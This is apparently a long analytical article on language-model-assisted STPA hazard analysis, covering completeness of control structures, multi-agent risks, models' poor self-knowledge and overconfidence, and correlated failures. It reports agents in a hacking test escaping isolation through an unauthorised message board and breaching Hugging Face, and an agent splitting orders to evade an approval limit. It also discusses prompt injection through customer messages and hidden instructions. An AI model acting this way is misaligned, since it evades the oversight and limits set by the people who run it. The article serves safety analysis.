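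A filled slot can still leave out hazards. The entry for refunds covers a second payment for the same order, but the agent could also send the money to someone other than the buyer, or refund 500 euros on a 50-euro order. All three errors belong to the same type. The handbook allows any number of entries per type and recommends asking whether an amount could be too large or too small. If the tool accepts only one entry per slot, the model may stop after the first error it generates. Code can check that a slot contains text, but not that the text describes the most dangerous case.

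### When the control structure has gaps

Tetteh and colleagues call their approach "completeness by construction", but this completeness applies only to the table, not to the system, because the code builds the slots from a control structure that the model drew freely. Suppose the model left out the shop's product team, which can rewrite the agent's prompt, raise the refund limit and connect new tools. These three actions would have added 12 slots, so the tool would cover only 28 of 40 slots, or 70%. It would still show every slot as filled, because the code creates no slots for an action that is missing from the control structure.

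Starting with an incomplete map is normal in STPA. The handbook requires only one controller, one action and one controlled process. Later steps should reveal missing controls and feedback, but somebody then has to go back and change the map. A program that goes through the map once, from top to bottom, can't do this unless its developers add a step for it. According to the handbook, there is no reason to deliberately leave out high-level information about a product that already exists, but an analysing model can include only what the description mentions or what the model can guess.

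The code creates slots only for control actions, so the slots also miss other kinds of influence. A customer who writes to the shop's agent has no authority over it, so an analyst would draw the message as an arrow for "other information", which the handbook allows besides control and feedback. But a language model may follow an instruction hidden in a message, for example to send another customer's address. The analysts could still identify the hidden instruction in step four, when they ask why the agent might send an email it should not send, but they would have to think of it without a blank to remind them.

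Two actions that are harmless separately can also cause a loss together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It can list events, change events and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to the colleagues reveals why. The context of an unsafe control action may include earlier actions, so a slot for "send email" could contain this case, but the model isn't required to consider it. A tool that asked about every ordered pair of different actions would need another 42 slots for the shop's seven actions.

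Doshi and colleagues used an adapted STPA to derive two requirements from the stakeholders' values. The emails must not contain private information unless the user agrees, and the agent must tell everyone invited to an event when it changes. They turned these into rules for a program outside the agent. The program blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, allows safe ones and asks the user about the rest. It does the same job as the permission layer in the shop's system, but also tracks which data have flowed where.

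Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that put private data in an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than a second language model's approval of each email, since that model might fail to detect that an appointment's title reveals private information. But the result holds only for the tools and data labels in the formal model. If the calendar labels a private appointment as public, the rules let the agent include it in an external email. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

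Their work suggests a partial remedy for gaps in the map. Agents increasingly connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool comes with a declaration of what it does. The shop could use code to compare these declarations with the control structure that the analysing model drew. This would reveal a refund tool that the model had left out, but not a missing product team or a connection that nobody declared.

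### Building hazards from an instruction

Doshi and colleagues limited their approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do anything. Household robots raise the same problem, since their owners can ask for almost anything in ordinary language. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts the analysis from the instruction rather than from a list of the robot's functions. In one example, a robot has to deliver hot soup while a child is playing.

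1. A language parser picks out the parts of the instruction that could matter, such as the child and the delivery.
2. The system looks up each part in a set of rules written by experts and retrieves its physical properties. A child moves suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery needs a steady grip.
3. A language model works out how these properties could combine to cause harm. If the child runs in front of the robot, the robot brakes hard, the soup spills and the child gets scalded.
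4. The model writes a safety requirement, using the robot's specifications and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. While the robot carries something hot, it must limit how hard it brakes.

The emergency stop works as its designers intended and still causes the injury. An analysis that considered collisions and spills separately would probably recommend the hard stop.

Chen and colleagues obtained 365 hazard scenarios from 48 situations. They compared their method, ARGOS, with two simpler ones that used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The first asked for hazards directly, and the second told the model to reason step by step about the physics. Gemini 3 Pro scored the results from 1 to 10. For uncovering rare or hidden risks, ARGOS averaged 8.21, the direct request 6.73 and the step-by-step prompt 6.57. When GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, the scores were 7.90, 6.51 and 5.35.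 Giving a model specific properties to reason about apparently helped it find unusual hazards, but telling it to reason step by step did not.

Three human reviewers also scored 108 of the scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the scores for rare or hidden risks on this sample.

| Method | Score from the model | Score from the human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |
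| Direct request | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 6.66 | 5.29 |

Chen and colleagues report that the model's scores were about 1.5 points too high. The error differed between methods, which affects the comparison. ARGOS led the direct request by 2.32 points in the model's scores but by only 0.83 in the people's scores. The people's scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 2.12 and 2.70. If each method supplied 36 of the 108 scenarios and these figures describe the spread between scenarios, the standard error of the difference is √((2.12² + 2.70²) / 36), or about 0.57. A lead of 0.83 is then about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. ARGOS's lead over the step-by-step prompt is much less likely to be chance. The reviewers disliked the step-by-step prompt because its answers were repetitive. They called such answers "correct nonsense", and one mentioned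 the risk of slipping six times.

All these scores measure the quality of the scenarios produced. Chen and colleagues had no list of hazards that a good analysis should have found, so they cannot tell how many ARGOS missed. ARGOS also depends on its rules. In another example, a robot carries a rose near a balloon, and ARGOS limits the force of the robot's arm because the rules mention thorns. The model without the rules only limited the speed, but a thorn can burst a balloon even when it moves slowly. If the experts had left thorns out of the rules, ARGOS would have had to rely on the model's information about roses.

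The same idea might work for software agents. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to refund an order that his late mother placed and to email him the details. The request involves an account holder who has died, a person who does not own the account, a payment and an email to a new address. Asking how these factors could combine would probably reveal the hazard that the agent sends the mother's purchase history to a relative who has no right to see it. The rules would have to describe data and permissions instead of weight and heat. The labels Doshi and colleagues propose for tools and data, such as "private" or "can write to the outside", could be a starting point. Analysts could also examine only a limited number of combinations. Ten factors form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and Chen and colleagues stopped at groups of three to keep the number manageable.

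### Agents that affect each other

When a company uses several agents, checking each one separately is not enough. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) of the Gradient Institute in Australia, covers agents that all belong to one organisation. In one invented example, a retailer has an agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits how much cash the stock ties up. The second agent starts delaying orders, so the first marks every order as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into pieces of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

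Slots for the individual agents might not reveal this. Each order of $9,999 is within the rules, so a permission layer that checks one order at a time would allow it. The problem appears only when somebody looks at a series of orders and asks why one agent keeps splitting them. The shop's refund limit has the same weakness if the agent can issue several refunds for one order.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations ask how *valid* a risk analysis is, meaning whether it measures what it should and supports the decisions people base on it. They do not test this advice in an experiment. They distinguish five kinds of validity and use them mainly to assess tests and simulations, but the same questions apply to an analysis written by a language model.

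- Content validity concerns whether the analysis covers all relevant cases. The shop's 28 filled slots cannot settle this, because the control structure may lack controllers.
- Criterion validity concerns agreement with a trusted standard or with what happens later. Hong and colleagues did not compare their hazards with either.
- Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the thing it is meant to capture. A high score for "rare risk" in the ARGOS study could mean that a scenario sounds unusual, even if it could never happen.
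- External validity concerns whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens if people act on a wrong result, for instance if the shop launches its agent because the table is full.

No single method is enough to answer all of these questions, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages. An organisation would start with simple simulations, continue with realistic tests in an isolated environment and a small pilot, and then monitor the full deployment. Each stage exposes more people to possible harm and should confirm what the previous one found. If it does not, the organisation should find out why before going on. The shop could therefore test some of its 28 slots early, for example by having testers ask for the same refund twice, or by starting a recall in the isolated environment and checking whether the notices get through.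 A pilot may hide problems between the agents, because people usually watch the agents more closely during a pilot than they will later.

Simulations also leave out parts of real use, because they often run for a short time, give the agents fewer tools or test one agent alone. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the shop's agent reveals private data in 1% of simulated conversations and the factor is 5, the shop should expect 5% in practice. This calculation does not work when the simulation shows no failures, because the result is zero whatever the factor. By a common statistical rule, no failures in 300 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so the shop should multiply that 1% by the factor instead. Reid and colleagues also warn against treating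 an absence of failures as evidence of safety, and recommend deliberately provoking rare failures.

Their report mostly concerns agents that fail because they are not capable enough. They wrote in 2025 that most risks for organisations came from such weaknesses, but that deception could become more important as models improve. In July 2026, by contrast, very capable OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

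OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart and had not enabled internet access or communication between them. They got both by exploiting its research infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and shared them with the others.

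A control structure drawn from the intended design would have shown no link between the agents. The handbook recommends grouping similar controllers to keep a diagram simple, so that two pilots become one "flight crew". An analyst would probably draw 1,200 copies of an agent as a single box, which would not show messages between copies. Slot enumeration would not have helped, because a link missing from the diagram gets no slots. If the analyst had drawn the link as an exchange of information between equals, the code would still have skipped it.

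STPA does offer ways to find such a link. If the analysts had listed "agents under test exchange information" as a hazard, they would have had to ask what prevents it and how that protection could fail. A tool could also create a blank for how each pair of components might communicate, even where the design shows no connection. The shop's agent, permission layer, supervisor, customer, account database, payment system and email system make 21 pairs. The tool should add one more pair for two copies of the agent, which might both write to the notes field of the same customer's account.

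This question is easy to recommend in hindsight, but a language model might not have found the link before July 2026, and people might not have acted on it if it had. Mylius's 2025 list of hazards for an AI agent already included unauthorised channels to the outside, but it did not identify the particular weakness in OpenAI's infrastructure. A fair test would use a model whose training data ended before the attack and give it only documents that existed by then. The testers would also need to count the other links the model suggested, because a model that suggests a hidden channel between every two components will include this one but be of little use to the people who have to check them all.

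## A model analysing a tool built on models like itself

Tetteh and colleagues' slot-filling tool is also an AI product. It can cite a safety standard that does not exist, and its results can change when a supplier updates the model behind it. They therefore had the tool carry out an STPA from a 227-word description of its own design. The shop would be in a similar position if its agent ran on Claude and the product team asked Claude to list the agent's hazards.

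### The tool as its own target system

The tool has several parts that direct one another. An engineer supplies the description and chooses the model. An ordinary program takes the model through the steps and creates the slots that the model fills. Other code checks the result, and a voting step compares the answers of several models. An export gate blocks the PDF of any report that fails the checks, but the engineer can release it by giving a written reason.

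Each model draws its own control structure from the description. Claude Opus 4.8 listed 13 losses and 15 hazards. The program created 156 slots from Opus's control structure, which must have contained 39 control actions. Opus filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. It probably filled some of them only because they were blank, since a single command such as exporting a report cannot stop too soon or last too long.

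The hazards look better, because most of them describe a state of the whole tool, as the handbook requires. In one, the tool sends confidential details of the target system to the company that runs the model. In another, the tool plays down hazards because it follows instructions that somebody hid in the system description. In a third, an engineer relies on a single run without knowing that a second run might have given a different result.

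Tetteh and colleagues say that they derived eight governance principles from this kind of analysis.

| Principle | What the tool must do | Unsafe action behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Record every call to a language model | A call leaves no trace |
| Run record | Record the inputs and settings of each run | Nobody can repeat a run because its settings are missing |
| Model version | Record the exact model used for each step | The model changes silently between two runs |
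| Data minimisation | Keep only fingerprints of prompts and answers, unless the engineer wants the full text | The logs keep sensitive material without need |
| Version of the principles | Record which set of principles applied to the run | Somebody changes the principles and leaves no record |
| Voting by meaning | Match findings that mean the same when combining several models | The tool drops a finding or counts it twice because the wording differs |
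| Gated release | Run the checks and record the outcome before releasing a report | A report that failed the checks goes out as if it had passed |
| Untrusted input | Treat the system description as data and report any instructions hidden in it | A tampered description steers the analysis or suppresses hazards |

Another 21 principles cover how the model should work. It should cover every control action, avoid inventing standards, write testable constraints, and finish with a list of what it may have missed. Tetteh and colleagues call the 29 principles the tool's constitution. In the main runs, the program added them to the start of its requests to the model, together with 58 general principles that Anthropic had published for Claude.

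### Finding the principles with text patterns

Tetteh and colleagues measure how many principles an analysis covers by searching it with regular expressions, which are patterns for words and combinations of words. A principle counts as covered if one of its patterns matches anywhere in the hazards, unsafe control actions or constraints. The patterns for the eight governance principles are strict, and those for the other 21 are deliberately loose. When two models analyse the same system, a match in either analysis is enough.

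Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all 8 governance principles and 18 of the other 21. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, covered 3 of the governance principles and 12 of the others. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the model's capability.

A match means only that certain words occur in the text. Tetteh and colleagues prove that if coverage is higher with one prompt than with another, the first analysis must contain a matching phrase that the second lacks. This lemma follows directly from their definition of coverage, and it does not show why the phrase is there or whether the entry around it is any good.

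A very long analysis might also match by accident. To check this, Tetteh and colleagues applied the patterns to 13 analyses of a car's emergency braking system, which contains no language model. The patterns for the first six governance principles never matched. The one for gated release matched once, in an entry about lane markings that happened to mention reported failures and a release. The prompt contained all the principles, but the weaker pair still scored 0 of 8 on the braking system, on an infusion pump and on a drone that lands itself, so a model does not simply repeat the principles whatever it is analysing.

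However, those zeros partly reflect the weakness of the pair. Tetteh and colleagues also ran single models on the same machines three times each. Sonnet 4 covered an average of 3.7 governance principles for the infusion pump, 0.7 for the brakes and 0.3 for the drone, compared with all 8 for the tool. The difference between machinery and an AI tool is therefore real, but smaller than comparing the stronger pair's 8 with the weaker pair's 0 suggests. Some of the matches for the pump may also be correct, since a pump records doses and runs on updatable software.

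The eight principles might also fit only this one tool, so Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant, designed by other people, that reviews code for security problems. Its description lists a language model, programs that check code, a step that reconciles several models, a gate for accepting changes, and a human maintainer, but does not mention logs, model versions or hidden instructions. The stronger pair again covered all 8 governance principles, and 17 of the other 21.

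### Derived from the design or taken from the prompt

Tetteh and colleagues write that the principles are derived and not asserted. The main runs cannot show this, because the prompt already contained the principles. Seven of the eight, all but the audit log, also tell the model which unsafe control action to write. The last column of the table above paraphrases those instructions.

The prompt's wording also turns up in the results. Opus's hazard about hidden instructions and the prompt list the same things an attacker might try, such as changing the scope, suppressing hazards and altering the constitution. One constraint for the code reviewer is that it must treat incoming code changes as "untrusted DATA", a phrase that appears in the prompt with the same capital letters. So the second tool shows that capable models can apply the eight principles to a new design that doesn't mention logs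 or versions, but not that they would have come up with the principles themselves.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Tetteh and colleagues ran for another purpose, to see how varying the prompt affects coverage. The weaker pair covered 6 of the 8 governance principles when the prompt included no principles, and 3 when it was given the full prompt.

| Models analysing the tool | Full prompt | No principles in the prompt |
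|---|---|---|
| Weaker pair | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Stronger pair | 8 of 8 | No result reported |

Over three runs with different random seeds, the average without principles was 4.7 hazards, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which fits counts of 6, 5 and 3. Even fairly weak models can therefore find several of these hazards without being told about them. The description helps them somewhat, though, because it mentions safeguards that the designers had already built in. The export gate, for example, is a strong hint that a report might get out too early.

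The table lacks the result that would best test the claim. If the stronger pair found all eight hazards without the principles, and did so for the code reviewer as well, "derived" would be a fair description. Cost cannot be the obstacle, as Tetteh and colleagues put the cost of all their experiments at tens of dollars.

They also support the claim with a mathematical argument. Let *C* be the set of principles in the prompt and Φ(*C*) the set of governance principles that the resulting analysis covers. One could start with a few principles, add whatever the analysis covers, and repeat:

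*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ ∪ Φ(*C*ₜ)

The process has converged when Φ(*C*) is a subset of *C*, because the analysis then adds nothing new. Tetteh and colleagues take the score of 8 out of 8 as a sign that their set has converged. But Φ(*C*) can contain only the eight principles for which they wrote patterns, and the full prompt already contains all eight. The condition would therefore hold however many of them the model covered, even none, and a ninth principle would go unnoticed. Starting from an empty prompt would be more informative. In the run that covered 6 of 8, the next step would have been to put those six in the prompt and see whether the models then found the other two. Tetteh and colleagues do say that they observed convergence without proving it, and that a finer measure might reveal further hazards.

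### The effect of longer descriptions and longer analyses

An exploratory run suggested that coverage rises as the prompt includes more principles and peaks only with the full set. Tetteh and colleagues report that they could not reproduce this when they fixed the random seed and turned off random sampling. These results are for the weaker pair.

| Principles in the prompt | Governance principles covered, first run | Average of three runs |
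|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic's general principles | 2 | 4.3 |
| The 21 principles on how to work | 3 | 2.7 |
| Both of these | 2 | 1.7 |
| Both, plus the eight governance principles | 3 | 3.0 |

Most of the differences could be chance. With only Anthropic's principles in the prompt, for example, the standard deviation was 2.1. But the table shows no evidence that telling the weaker pair about the governance principles helps it find the matching hazards. Tetteh and colleagues now argue that these hazards are intrinsic to AI tools, so a capable model finds them with or without the principles. They think the principles mainly help by improving how the tool behaves, which they tested separately.

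The pair also wrote more unsafe control actions with the empty prompt (144 in the first run) than with the full prompt (96), which gave the patterns more chances to match. The same problem affects the comparison between the two pairs, because the stronger pair wrote 380 and the weaker pair 96. Both GPT models had drawn control structures with only 12 control actions, less than a third as many as Opus, so much of the difference between the pairs arose before either had filled any slots.

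Tetteh and colleagues also varied the length of the description. They cut the original to 66 words for one version and expanded it to 490 for another, adding detail about how the parts work but no new parts.

| Length of the description | Governance principles (of 8) | Other principles (of 21) | Unsafe control actions | Governance principles per 100 unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 words | 4 | 16 | 60 | 6.7 |
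| 227 words | 3 | 12 | 48 | 6.2 |
| 490 words | 8 | 15 | 80 | 10.0 |

The scores for the original description match the weaker pair's. With the longest description, that pair covered all eight governance principles, as many as the stronger pair had covered with the original. So a model's ability cannot be the only limit, and a better description can make up for a weaker model, at least on this measure. Part of the increase comes from the larger amount of text. Per 100 unsafe control actions, the longest description still scores highest, but its score is 1.6 times the original's, down from 2.7 times.

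The analysis also depends on what the description mentions. The shortest version mentions the audit log but leaves out the voting step, so the analysis covered the principle about logs and missed the one about combining the models' findings. The results do not improve steadily with length, since the shortest description did slightly better than the original, but with one run per description, a difference of one principle is weak evidence.

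Tetteh and colleagues checked the patterns by having GPT-4o judge the analyses from the five prompts. In the run without any principles, GPT-4o found 2 governance principles where the patterns had found 6, and it found none in the other four runs. For the other 21 principles, its counts ranged from 5 to 21, while the patterns always found 12 or 13. Overall agreement was a kappa of 0.39, which Tetteh and colleagues call moderate. They trust the patterns more because GPT-4o sometimes made up its evidence. Both methods gave the run without principles the highest governance score, but if GPT-4o is right, that run covered only 2 of the 8 governance principles. Tetteh and colleagues report no such check for the stronger pair's score of 8.

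No safety engineer has scored any of the analyses either, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still missing. Until then, nobody knows whether an expert would consider the 15 hazards the important ones, or which others they would add.

### What models know about their own weaknesses

The eight governance principles are sensible rules for any software that produces safety documents. They mostly concern records, versions and the release of reports. None addresses hazards that the analysing model misses because of how it was trained. If the analysis omits the case of a customer who writes that the heater smells of eggs, even a perfect audit log will only identify which version of the model produced the analysis.

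One of the other 21 principles comes closer. It requires the model to end each analysis by listing the types of hazard it may have missed, and gives organisational, environmental and human factors as examples. A model can comply by repeating the examples, but it would need some knowledge of its own weaknesses to produce a useful list.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models have such knowledge. They measured how nine language models behaved in nine tests, which covered things like discrimination, cheating on tasks and breaking a company's rules. One test measured how often a model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer. They calculated this rate separately for each academic subject, asked the model to predict the rates, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. Across all tests, the correlation was 0.04, which is close to useless.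 It rose to 0.24 when the model could see the exact questions from the test.

Even that modest result had little to do with the particular model. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation with behaviour was 0.28. A model's behaviour correlated at 0.35 with other models' answers about themselves, and at 0.53 with those models' measured behaviour. Models' answers about themselves seem to reflect mostly how they expect AI assistants in general to behave.

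Models' predictions about themselves are also flattering. Where a high rate is harmful, models estimate their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject. So if the shop's team asks whether the agent would pay a refund to a customer who keeps insisting, and the analysing model is the same one the agent runs on, the answer "I would not" is poor evidence. The team would do better to ask how an AI assistant in general might behave, and better still to measure how the agent behaves.

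The three most capable models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a small improvement remains possible. Models differed most in how they discriminated and in how they followed rules as customer-service agents, and self-knowledge would be most valuable in these areas. But in the customer-service tests, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.22, even when the models saw how each task began.

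General knowledge of AI assistants is useful in a hazard analysis because many hazards are common to all of them, but it is no reason for the shop to choose an analysing model that matches its agent. Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model a record of its own past behaviour and had an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same record. The outside model's predictions were better, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19 for the models predicting themselves.

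Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, reached a similar result for models that read images, which the shop might use to check photographs of damaged goods. They showed each of 33 models two examples of a kind of task, such as counting objects or reading text, and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would get right. They then compared the kinds of task in pairs. The 26 open models whose answers followed the required format picked the kind they were worse at in 52% of cases, against 50% for guessing. Choosing the kind on which other models had the lower average accuracy was right in 94% of cases, because what is hard for one model is usually hard for all of them.

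An accurate overall estimate can hide such mistakes. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted it would get 86% of the questions right and got 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding details in large images, where it scored 94%. Someone who used its predictions to decide what to test first would have started with a task it did well.

Kim and Moon also let each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probability it assigned to its own answers. This average showed where a model was weaker than other models more clearly than its predictions did (a partial correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.12), and nobody had to mark the answers. A product team may therefore learn more from a handful of trial conversations than from a direct question, provided that the supplier gives access to these probabilities.

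### Judging the work of a similar agent

In a hazard analysis, the model usually starts with a design and has to find what is wrong with it. This resembles reviewing finished work, which Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied with 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent wrote a change to a program, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the change was correct.

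| Model | Estimated success after review | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers also had trouble telling good changes from bad ones. Given one correct and one failed change, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the correct one higher about 58% of the time, Opus 4.5 about 55% and Gemini 3 Pro about 51%. All three did slightly better when they saw only the task and not the proposed change, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. A well-written product description could have the same effect on a model analysing the product.

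Telling the reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking them whether the change was correct, made their estimates more realistic. They confidently predicted success for 45% of the changes that failed, down from 72%. This is encouraging for STPA, in which the analyst always asks how an action could lead to a hazard. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for correct and failed changes, so it had only become more pessimistic. The other two models lowered theirs more for the failed changes, which suggests that they had found real problems, but neither result was statistically significant on its own.

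Other studies also find overconfidence, but their results are a little more positive on models' ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models improved from one version to the next. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

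In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found a clearer advantage for a stronger model on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

These studies asked for probabilities. Step three of STPA does not need them, so a model can list a wrong refund even if it considers one very unlikely. Overconfidence does more damage when a model decides that a slot does not apply, that an existing safeguard is enough, or that one hazard should be tested before another. None of the studies had a model make these decisions, so we can only guess how much damage overconfidence does in practice.

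*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that models do poorly when asked directly to find the earliest step whose error made a group of agents fail. Finding the cause of a past failure ought to be easier than that, because there is a log to read. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that the step is harder to identify than the agent. A model that simply screened the logs named the right agent in 53% of one set of failed runs but the right step in only 19%. In a second set, it named the right agent in 42% of runs and the right step in 29%. A loss scenario needs the step because, if the shop knows only that its agent caused a wrong refund, it cannot tell whether to correct the order data or the refund rule.

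### Evidence that models do know something about themselves

Some experiments have found self-knowledge in language models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models that had been trained on records of it. In another, by Betley and colleagues, models trained on examples of insecure code could say that they write insecure code, without being trained to say so.

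Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in many other situations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models described themselves as more harmful after such training and as less harmful after further training had corrected the harmful behaviour, in line with separate measurements of how they behaved. The paper recommends asking models about themselves as an additional check during and after training, but warns that their answers are not sufficient for oversight.

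These findings are compatible with the poor results above. The harmful models had a strong tendency that affected much of what they did, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models in which situations they would misbehave more often. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of a single answer because it computes that property while producing the answer. No single computation includes how often the model gives in to users across many conversations. The shop needs to know how its agent behaves across many conversations to judge which ones it is likely to handle badly.

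Training might teach a model to predict its own behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so the predictions were partly about the models as they had been before. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own when they trained on the same data. A team with enough records of its agent's conversations could therefore train a separate model to predict the agent's failures and leave the agent unchanged.

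## Why different models can miss the same hazards

Since a model has little information about its own weaknesses, the shop might also use another company's model to analyse the agent and combine the two lists of hazards. The combined list lacks a hazard only if both models miss it. How much the second model helps depends on *failure independence*, which means that the second model is no more likely to miss a hazard when the first has missed it.

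### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose two analysts each miss 20% of the hazards. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 4% of hazards on average (20% of 20%). Engineers once hoped for a similar gain from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system combines the results. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why engineers can't rely on this gain. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes their model as follows. Some test cases are harder than others, so even teams that work separately tend to fail on the same ones.

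The same reasoning applies to hazards. Let *q* be the chance that an analyst of a certain kind misses a given hazard. For a language model, two analysts of the same kind could be two runs of one model with the same prompt. If they work separately, both miss this hazard with probability *q*². Averaged over all hazards, the chance of a joint miss is

E[*q*²] = (E[*q*])² + Var(*q*)

The term (E[*q*])² is the 4% of hazards that both analysts would miss if their misses were independent. The variance measures how much hazards differ in difficulty. It is never negative, so on average two analysts of the same kind cannot do better than independence, and they match it only if all hazards are equally hard to find. In every case in the table, a single analyst misses 20% of hazards on average.

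| What an analyst of this kind misses | Two analysts both miss | Three analysts all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazard 20% of the time | 4% | 0.8% |
| Half of the hazards 40% of the time, the other half never | 8% | 3.2% |
| One fifth of the hazards always, the rest never | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, neither a third analyst nor a thirtieth would find anything new.

A team can't tell from its two lists which row it is in, because the lists can agree closely either when they are complete or when both models miss the same hazards. A standard way to estimate the size of a population from two samples is to multiply the sample sizes and divide by the overlap. Suppose the shop's agent has 100 hazards and each model finds 80 of them. If 64 hazards appear on both lists, the estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct. But if both models miss the same 20, the lists are identical and the estimate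 is 80, so the team would wrongly conclude that it had found everything.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to analysts of different kinds. If *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ are the chances that analysts of kinds A and B miss a given hazard, the chance of a joint miss is

E[*q*ᴬ*q*ᴮ] = E[*q*ᴬ] E[*q*ᴮ] + Cov(*q*ᴬ, *q*ᴮ)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different models can miss the same hazards less often than they would if their misses were independent. For example, suppose model A misses technical hazards 30% of the time and social ones 10% of the time, model B does the reverse, and there are equally many of each. If misses are independent within each type, two runs of A both miss 5% of all hazards on average, as do two runs of B. A run of A and a run of B both miss only 3%, less than the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall, since each model misses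 20% of hazards.

A mixed pair also never does worse than the average of the two same-kind pairs, because (*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴮ)² cannot be negative. But it can do worse than two analysts of the better kind. If A is at least as likely as B to miss each hazard, the shop gains nothing from replacing one of two B analysts with an A.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written to one specification. The programs often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, attribute these shared failures to similar designs, similar reasoning and ambiguities that the programmers had read in the same way. The experiment showed that independence cannot be assumed in general, but it did not show how much failures overlap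 in other cases. Almeida and colleagues mention a later experiment by Cai and others, in which better training and a stable specification led to far fewer joint failures.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

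κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

Here *c*obs is the observed agreement on a set of multiple-choice questions. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds up these products over all options, and then averages over the questions. The expected agreement, *c*exp, depends on the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, *p*₁ and *p*₂. If every question has *m* options,

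*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

Suppose both models assign the correct option a probability of 80% on average, and each question has four options. Independent models would then agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the observed rate is 0.75, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

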